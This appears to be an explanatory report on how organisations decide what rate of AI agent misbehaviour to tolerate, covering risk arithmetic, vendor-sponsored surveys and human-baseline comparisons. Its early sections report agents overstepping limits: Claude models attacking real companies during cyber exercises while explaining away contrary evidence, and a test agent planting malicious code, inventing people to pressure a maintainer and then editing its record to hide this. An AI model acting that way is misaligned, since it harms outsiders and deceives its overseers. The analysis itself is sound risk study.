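# How organisations decide what rate of AI agent misbehaviour to tolerate

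## What it means to tolerate a rate of misbehaviour

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps through software tools, such as running commands or sending messages. Companies and public bodies use agents to write code, answer customers, sort email and respond to security alerts. Nobody yet knows how to build an agent that never does the wrong thing, so an organisation that lets one act on its own accepts some wrong actions. It either decides how many it will tolerate or discovers its limit by continuing to use the agent.

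Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that definitions of an agent vary, and uses the term for an AI system with tools that let it act. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that a language model chooses the actions, their order and their number during the task, which affects how anyone counts failures. A tester can check an ordinary program's steps in advance because somebody wrote them down, but an agent may take different steps each time it does the same task, and may take a handful of them or thousands.

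Misbehaviour means any agent action outside what its user or organisation authorised or would approve, whatever the cause. It need not do damage, and the word implies nothing about motive. (Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses "alignment" for roughly the opposite property. For AISI (2026), an aligned model reliably acts as intended and keeps within its limits.)

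People can disagree about what "would approve" covers. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent that did the paperwork of incident response: opening a chat channel, reading logs and drafting the report afterwards. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause of the fault before any human arrived and, without being told to, messaged a second agent to ask for a repair. A person reviewed the repair before it went live, Anthropic was content with the result, and agents there now do this routinely. If the security team had disliked it, the same message would have counted as misbehaviour.

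Permission settings, automated filters and people stop some misbehaviour before it takes effect. The residual rate is how often misbehaviour takes effect despite these checks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the same distinction in older safety fields, between inherent risk (before safeguards) and residual risk (after them). The tolerated rate is the residual rate at which an organisation keeps the agent running, whether or not anyone has stated it.

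### Four causes in one count

In March 2026 Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about its coding agent. The post gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action and describes several entries from the company's internal log of agent incidents.

An overeager agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. In one logged case, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect. Anthropic does not assign a cause to the log entry that best fits this description. In that case, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to a colleague.

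Hijacking, which engineers call prompt injection, happens when someone plants instructions in a file or web page and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Finally, a model might pursue a goal of its own. The published log entries include no example of either, and Anthropic wrote in March that it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice.

In September Anthropic reported on four incidents in which Claude models, set to find hidden data in cybersecurity exercises, broke into the systems of real outside organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In July Anthropic had described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it instead blamed two forms of misalignment, recklessness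 in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way favoured carrying on. None of the four causes fits these incidents neatly. They resemble overeagerness, but "honest mistake" is a poor description of explaining away evidence, and Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

Such difficulties are one reason to count error and misconduct together. An agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete may have been pursuing a conflicting objective, or it may have misread or lost track of its instructions. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of such incidents collected from public sources, used a classifier instructed to assume ordinary error when in doubt. Anthropic changed its diagnosis within six weeks, even though it had full transcripts and could rerun its own models from any point in them. A typical adopter has far less evidence.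 Clinton even calls an agent that drifts from its owner's intent "indistinguishable from an insider attack".

The other reason is practical. Deleting a database does the same damage whatever the agent was trying to do, and Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) instead groups causes by the intent of whoever deployed the agent. Its category of unintentional harm includes hijacked and misconfigured agents, and also a hypothetical agent that is told to reduce cancellations, finds that making customers feel guilty works, and escalates to harassing them.

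A single count is a sensible place to start, but using one does not mean an organisation should tolerate every kind of event equally often. It might reasonably want to know three things before deciding.

Intent, or its equivalent in a model, matters because it affects whether better instructions would help. Anthropic reran parts of its incidents with altered evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. When given more clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, mostly continued when the evidence of a real target grew stronger, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it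 said an attack would harm real people. An organisation can probably fix failures like Opus 4.7's with clearer instructions, but it should be much less confident that they would fix failures like Mythos 5's.

Concealment is worse for the count itself. Any count misses some events, but if the agent covers its tracks, the count misses the worst ones first, and a low figure is no longer reassuring. The investigation by Järviniemi and colleagues followed an incident at AISI in July 2026, when an agent under test tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Incident Report* recounts that after someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its own four incidents.

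Unlike human employees, all copies of a model have the same tendencies, so a failure in one place may also occur in all the others. Four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. Using several suppliers may help less than expected, since Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar results in models from other providers. Innocent errors can repeat in the same way as misconduct, but a developer who finds a fault can correct it for every copy.

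### Units, exposure and severity

AISI ran one type of exercise 122 times with seven models and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of the runs (8%). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none. AISI also notes that most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity by one agent, so it is also defensible to say that agents misbehaved mainly once. All these figures are correct, but none is an estimate of how often agents would misbehave in an office, because the testers had deliberately opened internet access and switched off safety filters.

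A rate needs a unit, such as per action, per task, per session or per year. It also needs an exposure, the number of actions, tasks or hours over which it applies. Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows how much the choice of exposure can change a rate. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents comprising six runs. Counting each run as one transcript, that is about one in 23,500. It later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and ended with four incidents and seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, although the models had not improved, because most of the added transcripts offered little opportunity for this kind of failure.

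Sometimes the available data determine which unit an organisation can use for its rate. When Anthropic studied agents that its customers had built, it could see individual tool calls (one use of one tool) but could not reliably link them into sessions. Its figures therefore give more weight to deployments that make many calls in a row, and nobody can convert the figures into a rate per task.

Suppose an organisation's agents take 50,000 actions a month, and one action in 10,000 is dangerous and gets past every check. The expected number of events is the rate times the exposure:

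50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5 a month

If a company's agents take 50,000 actions a month and 99.99% of those actions are safe, the company can expect about sixty dangerous events a year. If a typical task takes 100 actions, the agents complete 500 tasks a month and just under 1% of tasks go wrong. A supplier could truthfully advertise 99.99% safe actions to a customer who has a dangerous event every six days.

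The chance of at least one event takes one more step. If p is the probability that a single action is dangerous, the probability that it is fine is 1 - p. The probability that n independent actions are all fine is (1 - p)^n, so the probability of at least one dangerous action among them is

1 - (1 - p)^n

With p at one in 10,000, this gives:

| Actions (n) | Chance of at least one dangerous action |
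|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

While n times p is small, the chance of at least one misbehaviour in a month is close to n times p, so in the first two rows it grows almost in proportion to the number of actions. By 50,000 actions, fewer than one month in a hundred is free of misbehaviour.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that events are independent. Each step of an agent's work feeds the next, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* stresses, so one bad turn can lead to several more, and AISI's 19 actions were clustered in this way. Clustering leaves the average at five a month, but the formula no longer holds. If the same events arrived in bursts of ten at random times, there would be one burst every two months on average, and only about 39% of months would contain any event. An organisation could see several quiet months, conclude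 that its agent was safe, and then have ten failures in an afternoon.

Deciding what rate to tolerate also requires an estimate of severity. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) that a risk estimate consists of a probability, the event it applies to, and how bad the consequences are. Clinton's quick calculation for agents multiplies scope (whether the agent could reach one file or the whole organisation) by severity (whether the result would be an annoyance or a true incident).

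Reversibility is one crude measure. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls and judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible, such as sending a customer an email. At that rate, 400 of the 50,000 monthly actions would be irreversible. If dangerous actions were no more likely than others to be irreversible, the organisation would have one irreversible dangerous action about every two years. That assumption is surely too optimistic, because being hard to undo is part of what makes an action dangerous. If half the dangerous actions were irreversible, there would be thirty a year.

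### Stated and implied limits

An organisation states a limit when someone with the authority to do so commits to it in advance, for example by deciding that the agent will stop after more than one residual event in a quarter. Clinton insists that accepting a risk is a deliberate act by people entitled to accept it, supported by a risk register and an executive council. His own example, however, limits severity rather than rate. Anthropic approved the incident-response agent because the worst outcome its security team could construct was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a channel already closed to outsiders. Where the worst case really is that mild, frequency hardly matters, but this approach relies on the team having thought of the worst case.

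Other limits exist only because nobody shut down the source of the risk. HSE faced this with Britain's older nuclear reactors, which were built without modern methods of estimating risk, and with French reactors that were close enough to affect southern England but could not be included in British estimates. It described the risk from both as one that "exists and is accepted". Ziosi and colleagues find something similar among AI developers, whose safety frameworks tend to judge risks one at a time and often don't state criteria for the total risk.

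A firm that learns its agent misbehaves five times a month and keeps it running is tolerating that rate. This does not show what rate would make the firm stop the agent, which might be six a month or fifty. If nobody has counted, the firm is tolerating a rate it does not know. An organisation may also keep accepting a risk after its reasons for doing so no longer hold. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and concedes that it was too slow to revisit that judgement as models became more capable.

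Carrying on in ignorance may not count as tolerating a risk. HSE defined tolerability as "a willingness to live with a risk so as to secure certain benefits", with confidence that somebody is controlling the risk properly. People who tolerate a risk in this sense keep it under review and reduce it further when they can. HSE kept "acceptable" for risks that people will take more or less as they are. Clinton's "accept" is closer to HSE's "tolerate". HSE treated negligible risks separately, giving the example of death by lightning, which has a chance of about one in ten million a year and hardly changes how anyone behaves. Five dangerous actions a month are not negligible, even at a rate of 0.01%. An organisation may still have good reason to tolerate them if the agent's work is worth it and someone is trying to bring the number down.

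An agent may also benefit some people while putting others at risk. The maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had no part in the test and nothing to gain from it. HSE held that the people who bear a risk should have the final say on whether it is tolerable, and noted that people accept far less risk when others impose it than when they choose it themselves. A firm whose agent can write to strangers, or change software they use, is partly deciding for those strangers when it sets a tolerated rate.

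## What surveys show adopters accept

Few organisations publish how often their agents misbehave, so most public evidence about adopters comes from surveys, many of them from 2026. In these surveys, managers say whether an agent has caused trouble and what the firm lets its agents do. The answers give a fair idea of what firms permit but are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave.

### How many firms report trouble

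The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA, 2026), a non-profit that publishes guidance on computer security, ran a survey about agent incidents in January 2026 for the security company Token Security. A few months earlier it had run a similar survey for another security company, Zenity, reported in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed managers for Cequence Security, as Mascellino reported in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026). The Harris Poll surveyed chief information officers (CIOs), the executives who run a company's computing, for the software company Dataiku, as The News International reported in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026). Economist Enterprise, the business-services arm of The Economist Group, ran a survey with support from the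 data-security company Rubrik and described it in *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026).

| Sponsor | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataiku | 685 CIOs in eight countries | An agent broke company policy in a way that hit the business or its customers | 31% |
| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
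| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| Cequence Security | 202 IT and security decision-makers at firms with 1,000 or more employees | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |
| Rubrik | 804 senior managers at firms with revenue of at least $500 million | A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% |

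Sampling error is far too small to explain a spread from 31% to 98%. Most of the spread must come from who answered and how they understood the terms, so any one of these percentages, quoted alone, mostly reflects the definition respondents had in mind.

EMA's answer options show how much the definition matters. According to TechInformed, 29% of respondents reported measurable impact on the organisation and 36% reported a near miss that somebody caught before it had a material effect, which together make up the 65%. That total includes any firm whose software stopped an agent at the last moment, even though no misbehaviour took effect and the firm's residual rate might be zero. The 29% is closer to the share of firms with residual misbehaviour, but an unauthorised action can also take effect without doing measurable harm.

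CSA's 65% matches EMA's figure by coincidence, since the two surveys seem to count different things. More than half of EMA's cases were near misses. Apparently none of CSA's were, as no respondent to its Token Security survey said there had been no material business impact. Respondents named data exposure (61%), operational disruption (43%) and financial loss (35%) among the consequences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* adds that 41% named unintended actions in business processes. These percentages presumably cover only the firms that had an incident.

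Answers to the same survey question have been reported in different ways. In the Zenity survey, 53% of respondents said that agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes", in the Cloud Security Alliance's (CSA's) later wording, and 8% said that agents never do. CSA's headline used the 53%. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, called scope violations routine for nine organisations in ten. He appears to have counted everyone who did not answer "never", including those who reported only occasional violations, so "routine" is an odd description.

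Every sponsor in the table sells software for building, securing or managing agents. Token Security and Zenity each paid for a survey and wrote the questions jointly with CSA's analysts, though CSA did the analysis. Rubrik sells a product for undoing agents' mistakes, and it stressed in its survey announcement that only 30% of organisations have robust, tested ways to do that. A sponsor can influence which events the questionnaire covers, and a broader definition of trouble produces a higher figure. This doesn't make the answers false, and the survey Dataiku sponsored had the lowest figure.

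Sponsors can also misreport what respondents said. Cequence Security announced in *New Cequence & EMA Research* that 31% of agent pilots "have been paused indefinitely, discontinued, or abandoned". According to TechInformed, EMA had asked managers what happened to most of their pilots that did not reach production. Nineteen per cent said they had paused them indefinitely, and 12% said they had discontinued or abandoned them. The 31% is therefore a share of managers describing their unsuccessful pilots. The share of all pilots that firms paused or abandoned could be much lower or higher.

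Differences between countries are hard to interpret too. In the Dataiku survey, 53% of British CIOs reported a policy breach with consequences, against 31% worldwide. If Harris split its sample evenly between countries, about 86 respondents were British and the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. In another Harris survey a year earlier, 43% of British data leaders had delayed or blocked an agent, the lowest share of any country surveyed, against 58% of Americans, according to Decision Marketing's *UK data chiefs ‘most trusting and least cautious’ over AI*. British firms may have had more breaches because they were careless, but the two surveys questioned different kinds of executive, and British firms may simply run more agents.

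### From a share of firms to a rate

Even if 65% of firms did have an incident last year, calculating a rate of misbehaviour would also require knowing how many incidents each firm had and how much work its agents did.

The formula for the chance of at least one event, 1 - (1 - p)^n, gives a rough conversion when run backwards. If p is small and n is large, (1 - p)^n is very close to e^(-λ), where λ is n times p, the expected number of events. For CSA's figure:

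1 - e^(-λ) = 0.65

λ = -ln(0.35) ≈ 1.05

So 65% of firms would have at least one incident if the average firm expected about 1.05 a year. Converting this to a rate per action requires knowing how many actions each firm's agents take. If they take a million a year, the rate is about one incident per million actions. If they take 600,000, like the organisation with 50,000 a month in the earlier example, it is about one in 570,000. At only 10,000 a year, it would be one in 9,500. The survey result is consistent with all of these rates, which differ by up to a factor of about a hundred, and respondents' yes-or-no answers are not enough to determine which is right.

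Yes-or-no questions also become uninformative once incidents are common. A firm that expects three a year has a 95% chance of at least one, and a firm that expects sixty is practically certain to have one, so both would nearly always answer yes, though the second expects twenty times as many. The Economist Enterprise figure of 98% corresponds to about 3.9 expected incidents per firm, and Dataiku's 31% to about 0.37. The first percentage is about three times the second, but the implied count is about ten times as high. These counts may not be annual, because the results are reported as incidents that firms have "already" had, or that CIOs "have watched", with no period given.

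The figure of 1.05 also depends on the assumptions that every firm expects the same number of incidents and that incidents are independent. The average across all firms in CSA's survey would be 0.65 if every affected firm had exactly one incident and 6.5 if each had ten, but the share of firms affected would be 65% either way. Firms surely differ a lot in how heavily they use agents, and agent failures tend to come in clusters. Both make the true average higher than the formula gives, so 1.05 is probably too low, at least for the kinds of incident that respondents noticed and had in mind.

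Firms giving their agents more work could explain an apparent rise in incidents. The share of firms reporting at least one incident in CSA's surveys rose from 47% in late 2025 to 65% in January 2026, which implies that the expected number of incidents per firm rose from 0.63 to 1.05. If firms had given their agents two-thirds more work in between, that alone would explain the increase, even if the agents were just as reliable. The change in wording from "security incident" to "incident" might also account for much of it.

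Respondents also can't report incidents that nobody noticed. In the Token Security survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their organisation's agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. In EMA's survey, 46% could not easily produce a full record of a particular agent's actions over the previous 30 days, and seven of the 202 organisations usually heard about out-of-scope behaviour first from a customer or partner. A firm that installs better logging may well change its answer about incidents from "no" to "yes" the following year, and its agents would then look worse in the survey because its managers had become more careful.

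Documented cases are much rarer than the surveys suggest. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. In CSA's survey alone, 65% of 418 respondents, or about 272, reported incidents. Some of those incidents may have involved attackers, and Cyera excludes such cases. Even so, either firms keep most incidents private or most are too minor for anyone to write up, and probably both are true.

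### What firms allow

Questions about permissions are easier to answer, since a manager usually knows whether a person has to approve an agent's changes. In June, July and August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked its readers and panel members whether agents are allowed to change production systems, which customers and staff depend on, without human review once automated tests have passed.

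In August, 32% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents already allowed production changes without human review for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were working towards allowing them within a year (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). Together these groups made up 56% of respondents, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42% over the same month.

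Plumb argues that this was a meaningful shift within the group surveyed. People with the final say on AI purchases made up 53% of August's 140 respondents, up from 44% in July, but support also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share doesn't explain the fall. However, VentureBeat surveyed a separate, self-selected group each month. Only about 118 of August's respondents worked at organisations that deploy agents, so the 56% has a margin of error of about nine points.

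Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* reports that in June 66% of 157 respondents allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. The share then rose to 75% before falling to 56% in August. The June figure appears to include organisations without autonomous agents, and including them in August would lower that month's figure to 47%. The fall in August may well be real, since Plumb reports that the rise in support for human review was statistically significant. But some of the movement probably reflects who happened to answer, because large companies seldom rewrite their release rules twice in three months.

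What these firms thought of the tests is more surprising. In June only one respondent in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation, and half had already released an agent that passed internal tests and then failed a customer, as Machine Learning Times reported. Two-thirds were nonetheless willing, or preparing, to let such tests decide alone. By August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release had seen at least one such failure in the previous twelve months. (This might not be an increase: the question also covered other features built on language models, and the 61% leaves out organisations that do no testing.)

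A firm can reasonably rely on a test it doesn't fully trust if the change is minor and easy to reverse. VentureBeat's wording about low-risk agents suggests that many respondents were thinking of such changes. Others were only planning to drop human review, and may have expected the tests to improve first. Neither group said it would accept customer-facing failures at the current rate.

In the July results of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the firms most likely to remove people from the process were those that had suffered a failure after a successful test. The most likely explanation seems to be that firms that use agents heavily have both more failures and more reason to automate the review, although those that had failures may instead have learned that they could survive them. Firms that had not yet had a failure accounted for most of the growth in trust that month.

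Elsewhere, organisations usually decide how much freedom to give agents by type of task. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which reports on the Token Security survey, found that 53% of organisations let agents work alone on low-risk tasks and have people review riskier actions. Another 24% keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13% describe their agents as fully autonomous. A survey of 1,100 technology workers by the developer site Stack Overflow also found that most organisations limit what agents may do alone (Salivio, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, 2026).

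Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, also found that 13% of organisations rely exclusively on fully autonomous agents. Its respondents said that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. If each action counted as a decision, staff at the organisation with 50,000 actions a month would have to check 34,500 of them, or more than 1,600 every working day, so the respondents must have been thinking of larger decisions or guessing.

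CSA also asked what happens when an agent goes beyond its scope, and the answers come closest to an admission that organisations tolerate misbehaviour. Only 11% said their systems block the action automatically, while 38% said a person must approve it and 24% said it must be logged. If the action is only logged, it still goes ahead, and almost a quarter of these organisations would have a standing policy of allowing a known kind of misbehaviour as long as it is recorded. That may be sensible when an agent opens the wrong folder, but less so when it emails the wrong client.

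### Conditions in place of numbers

The polling company Censuswide surveyed 200 senior leaders at large American and Canadian organisations for the cloud consultancy Caylent. *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) reports that 98% would let agents change production systems autonomously with the right safeguards in place, while 2% said no set of conditions would make this acceptable.

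Caylent's 98% is compatible with the 42% of VentureBeat's August respondents who expected to keep human review, since one person could sincerely give both answers. Caylent's figure includes everybody who could imagine sufficient safeguards, while VentureBeat asked what organisations were doing or expected to do. Almost anybody will agree to something "with the right safeguards", so the 98% mostly measures how few people object in principle.

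Caylent's report lists security scanning, audit trails, the ability to roll back changes, and controls on how much damage one action can do. These would help prevent, trace, undo and contain failures, but none sets a maximum failure rate. Many firms seem to have deployed agents without such controls. In Caylent's survey, 59.5% of respondents said their organisations already run agents autonomously in production. In the Economist Enterprise survey, where every respondent's organisation had agents operating, only 30% had robust and fully tested rollback. Because the samples differ, the surveys can't establish how many firms run autonomous agents without such rollback, but the number is unlikely to be small.

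The published results of these surveys don't include a number of failures that respondents would accept, whether per task, per month or per year. Related questions suggest that many organisations would struggle to give one. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) covers a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Only 14% said their organisation had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders, and 21% said they had a mature system for governing agents. Deloitte's examples of maturity are clear boundaries on what an agent may decide, real-time monitoring and audit trails, but an organisation could have all of these without knowing how many failures it would accept.

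A single number might also leave out explainability, which adopters care about. In the 2025 Harris survey for Dataiku, which covered more than 800 senior data executives, 80% considered an accurate AI decision that nobody can explain riskier than a wrong one that somebody can, according to Virtualization Review (2025). Taken literally, this answer means they would accept more errors in return for explanations, though probably not many more. Still, 52% said they had acted on concerns about explainability by delaying or blocking an agent.

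A better survey would state how much work the agent does and ask for a threshold. For example, it could ask, "If an agent handles 500 customer requests a month, how many must it get badly wrong before you withdraw it?" Many managers might answer "I don't know", which would also be useful to learn.

### What continued use reveals

If organisations haven't stated their limits, one could try to infer them from their behaviour. Economists call this revealed preference. If a firm knows that its agent misbehaves and keeps it running, it presumably values the agent's work more than it minds the misbehaviour. The Economist Enterprise survey looks like an example. Nearly all the organisations had suffered a disruptive incident, nine in ten expected more incidents regardless of the safeguards they adopted, and all still had agents in operation.

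The last of these facts is uninformative, however, because only companies with agents in operation could take part. A company that withdrew all its agents after a bad incident could not have appeared in the sample. If a company with fifty agents shut down only the one that caused the incident, it would still appear to have changed nothing.

EMA's survey supports a firmer inference because it also included organisations that were only evaluating agents. In it, 46% of respondents were expanding agents across several departments and another 31% were moving successful prototypes into production, for a total of 77%. The survey also found that 65% had seen an agent act out of scope. These two figures add up to 142%, so at least 42% of respondents must belong to both groups. The minimum overlap between the expanding group and organisations that suffered measurable impact is only 6%, although the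 true overlap is probably much larger. Many organisations therefore continue adopting agents after learning that one has exceeded its authority, and at least a few continue after one has harmed them.

Even for those firms, past incidents are a poor guide to the rate they would tolerate. Managers who think they have fixed the fault are accepting the rate they now expect, which may be far below the rate they experienced. A firm's decision to keep using agents also doesn't show how many more incidents would make it stop.

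Competition also makes it harder to infer acceptance from continued use. In the Economist Enterprise survey, 90% said that they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them, which Economist Enterprise attributes to competitive pressure. A manager might prefer that every company slow down and still refuse to be the only one that does. Continued use then shows what the firm will put up with while its rivals use agents, which could be much more than its managers think wise. Other evidence also suggests that adopters are not content. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half of whom said that their AI could act on its own. Many of these respondents lack the confidence in control that HSE's definition of tolerability requires.

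Some organisations do stop using agents, mostly before an agent is in full use. Mascellino reported that security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of the stalled pilots in EMA's survey. A pilot is easy to abandon because few people depend on it. Once a department has reorganised its work around an agent, stopping it is disruptive, and managers may tolerate a rate of misbehaviour they would have rejected at the outset.

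## Comparing agents with the people who did the work before

An organisation that has never considered what error rate to allow an agent can start from the rate it allows its staff. If a firm has accepted for years that its clerks get 2% of refunds wrong, an agent that also gets 2% wrong seems no worse. The error or misconduct rate of the people who do, or did, the same work is called the human baseline, and requiring a system to match it is probably the most common way to set a limit. Railway engineers have a similar rule, that a new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. The comparison is easy to explain to a board or a customer, and it stops people from expecting the agent to be perfect when the staff never were. But when researchers have asked people what error rate they would accept from a system, the answers have been stricter than the human baseline.

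### What people say they would accept

Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, posted a questionnaire to 500 physicians and 500 members of the public, chosen at random across Sweden. The questionnaire described three medical tasks and how well people currently perform them, then asked respondents how many missed cases and needless referrals they would accept from an AI system. In one task, a nurse decides which patients with chest pain to refer.

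| | Emergencies referred, per 100 (sensitivity) | Other patients not referred, per 100 (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse today | 84 | 34 |
| Physicians' minimum for AI | 95 | 50 |
| Public's minimum for AI | 100 | 50 |

The nurse misses 16 emergencies in 100. Physicians would let an AI system miss five, and the public would accept none. A system can easily catch every emergency if nothing else matters. As Arvidsson put it in University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, "just make it say that everyone is sick". Making a given system more cautious normally increases needless referrals. These respondents wanted fewer missed emergencies and fewer needless referrals, so they were asking for a system that is better at telling emergencies from patients who don't need referral. The nurse refers 84 in 100 emergencies and 66 in 100 patients who don't need referral, a ratio of about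 1.3. The physicians' minimum implies a ratio of 1.9.

Both groups also demanded better than human performance in the other two tasks, sore-throat triage and spotting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. The public's answer on chest pain is hard to use as a limit, because no amount of testing can prove that a system never misses.

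*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a case at a Copenhagen hospital. The radiology department had spent almost a year planning how an algorithm would grade knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, and the algorithm got the first patient wrong. After this error, the team asked staff at a morning meeting what error rate they would accept from people reading such X-rays, and then from AI. The 44 answers they analysed averaged 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

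In an earlier validation study, the algorithm had an error rate of 13%, nearly twice what the staff would accept from AI. Human readers doing the same task in research conditions got 10–14% wrong when measured against experts, so they barely met the staff's standard for people. The poll was informal, and everyone answered the question about people first, which may have influenced the second answer. The team also excluded a 45th respondent, who would have accepted error rates of 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, narrowing the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3.

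Interviews suggest the same thing. For *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 Swedish women at a breast-screening clinic and concluded that they "expect and demand more from an AI than a radiologist". Many of the women would still accept AI if it found more cancers.

A British survey found almost no double standard between people and AI. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease...*, had 181 people, most of them with the eye disease, rank 13 ways of reading their scans. The options differed in error rate, speed, whether a person or AI read the scan first, and whether anyone checked the result. Error rate and checking mattered most. On average, respondents slightly preferred a human first reader, but an improvement of about 0.15 percentage points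 in the error rate would have outweighed that preference. The average may hide strong preferences in opposite directions, and more than half of those who started the survey did not finish it. An advantage of ranking complete options is that respondents have to decide what they would give up for a better machine. When asked for separate limits for people and machines, they may just state an ideal for the machine.

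All these studies concern diagnostic AI, which classifies images or patients but does not send emails or change databases. There is less evidence about workplace tools. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) found that 24.1% of 170 respondents considered accuracy "extremely important" in AI tools they used for work, against 8.8% for tools they used in private. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of 2,700 decision-makers for the software company SAS, in which 66% trusted agentic AI and about three-quarters trusted generative AI more broadly. People seem to demand more accuracy when the output matters to their job, and to trust a system less when it acts by itself. Neither survey asked how many errors would be too many, and nobody seems to have asked managers the Swedish question about agents.

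### Reasons for a stricter standard

People often worry that machines repeat their errors. Lenskjold and colleagues note that regulators usually approve medical algorithms in a fixed form, which gives the same answer for the same image on day one and day 100.

Agents built on language models are less predictable than that. Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *CoworkerBench*, gave agents a simulated working day in an office job, with other language models playing the colleagues, and ran each of 100 tasks three times. The best agent, Astra 6.2 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 68.2% of single runs. If it had always repeated its failures, it would have solved about 68% of tasks in all three runs and never solved the others. If every run had been an independent draw with the same chance of success, the expected results would have been:

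solved every time: 0.682³ ≈ 32%

solved at least once: 1 - 0.318³ ≈ 97%

The actual figures were 50% and 84%, roughly halfway between these extremes. The agent consistently fails some tasks, but on about a third of all tasks it succeeds in one run and fails in another.

Different models can also share a weakness that people lack. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* (2026), two audiologists and four models answered 16 deliberately hard cases. In 11 cases, all four models made a critical error and neither audiologist did. The sample is tiny and the models date from 2025, so the results don't establish a typical error rate, but they give reason to doubt that one model will catch another's mistakes. Barres and colleagues found something similar when they asked five models whether an agent had handled its day well, without giving them a checklist. Four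 of the five objected to fewer than half of the failed runs.

Repeated errors also tend to arrive together. A firm that can repair one wrong refund a week may be unable to repair 52 at once, so it has good reason to be stricter with an agent than with a person. It could also limit how many cases the agent handles before someone checks a sample, which addresses the problem more directly than requiring a lower average error rate.

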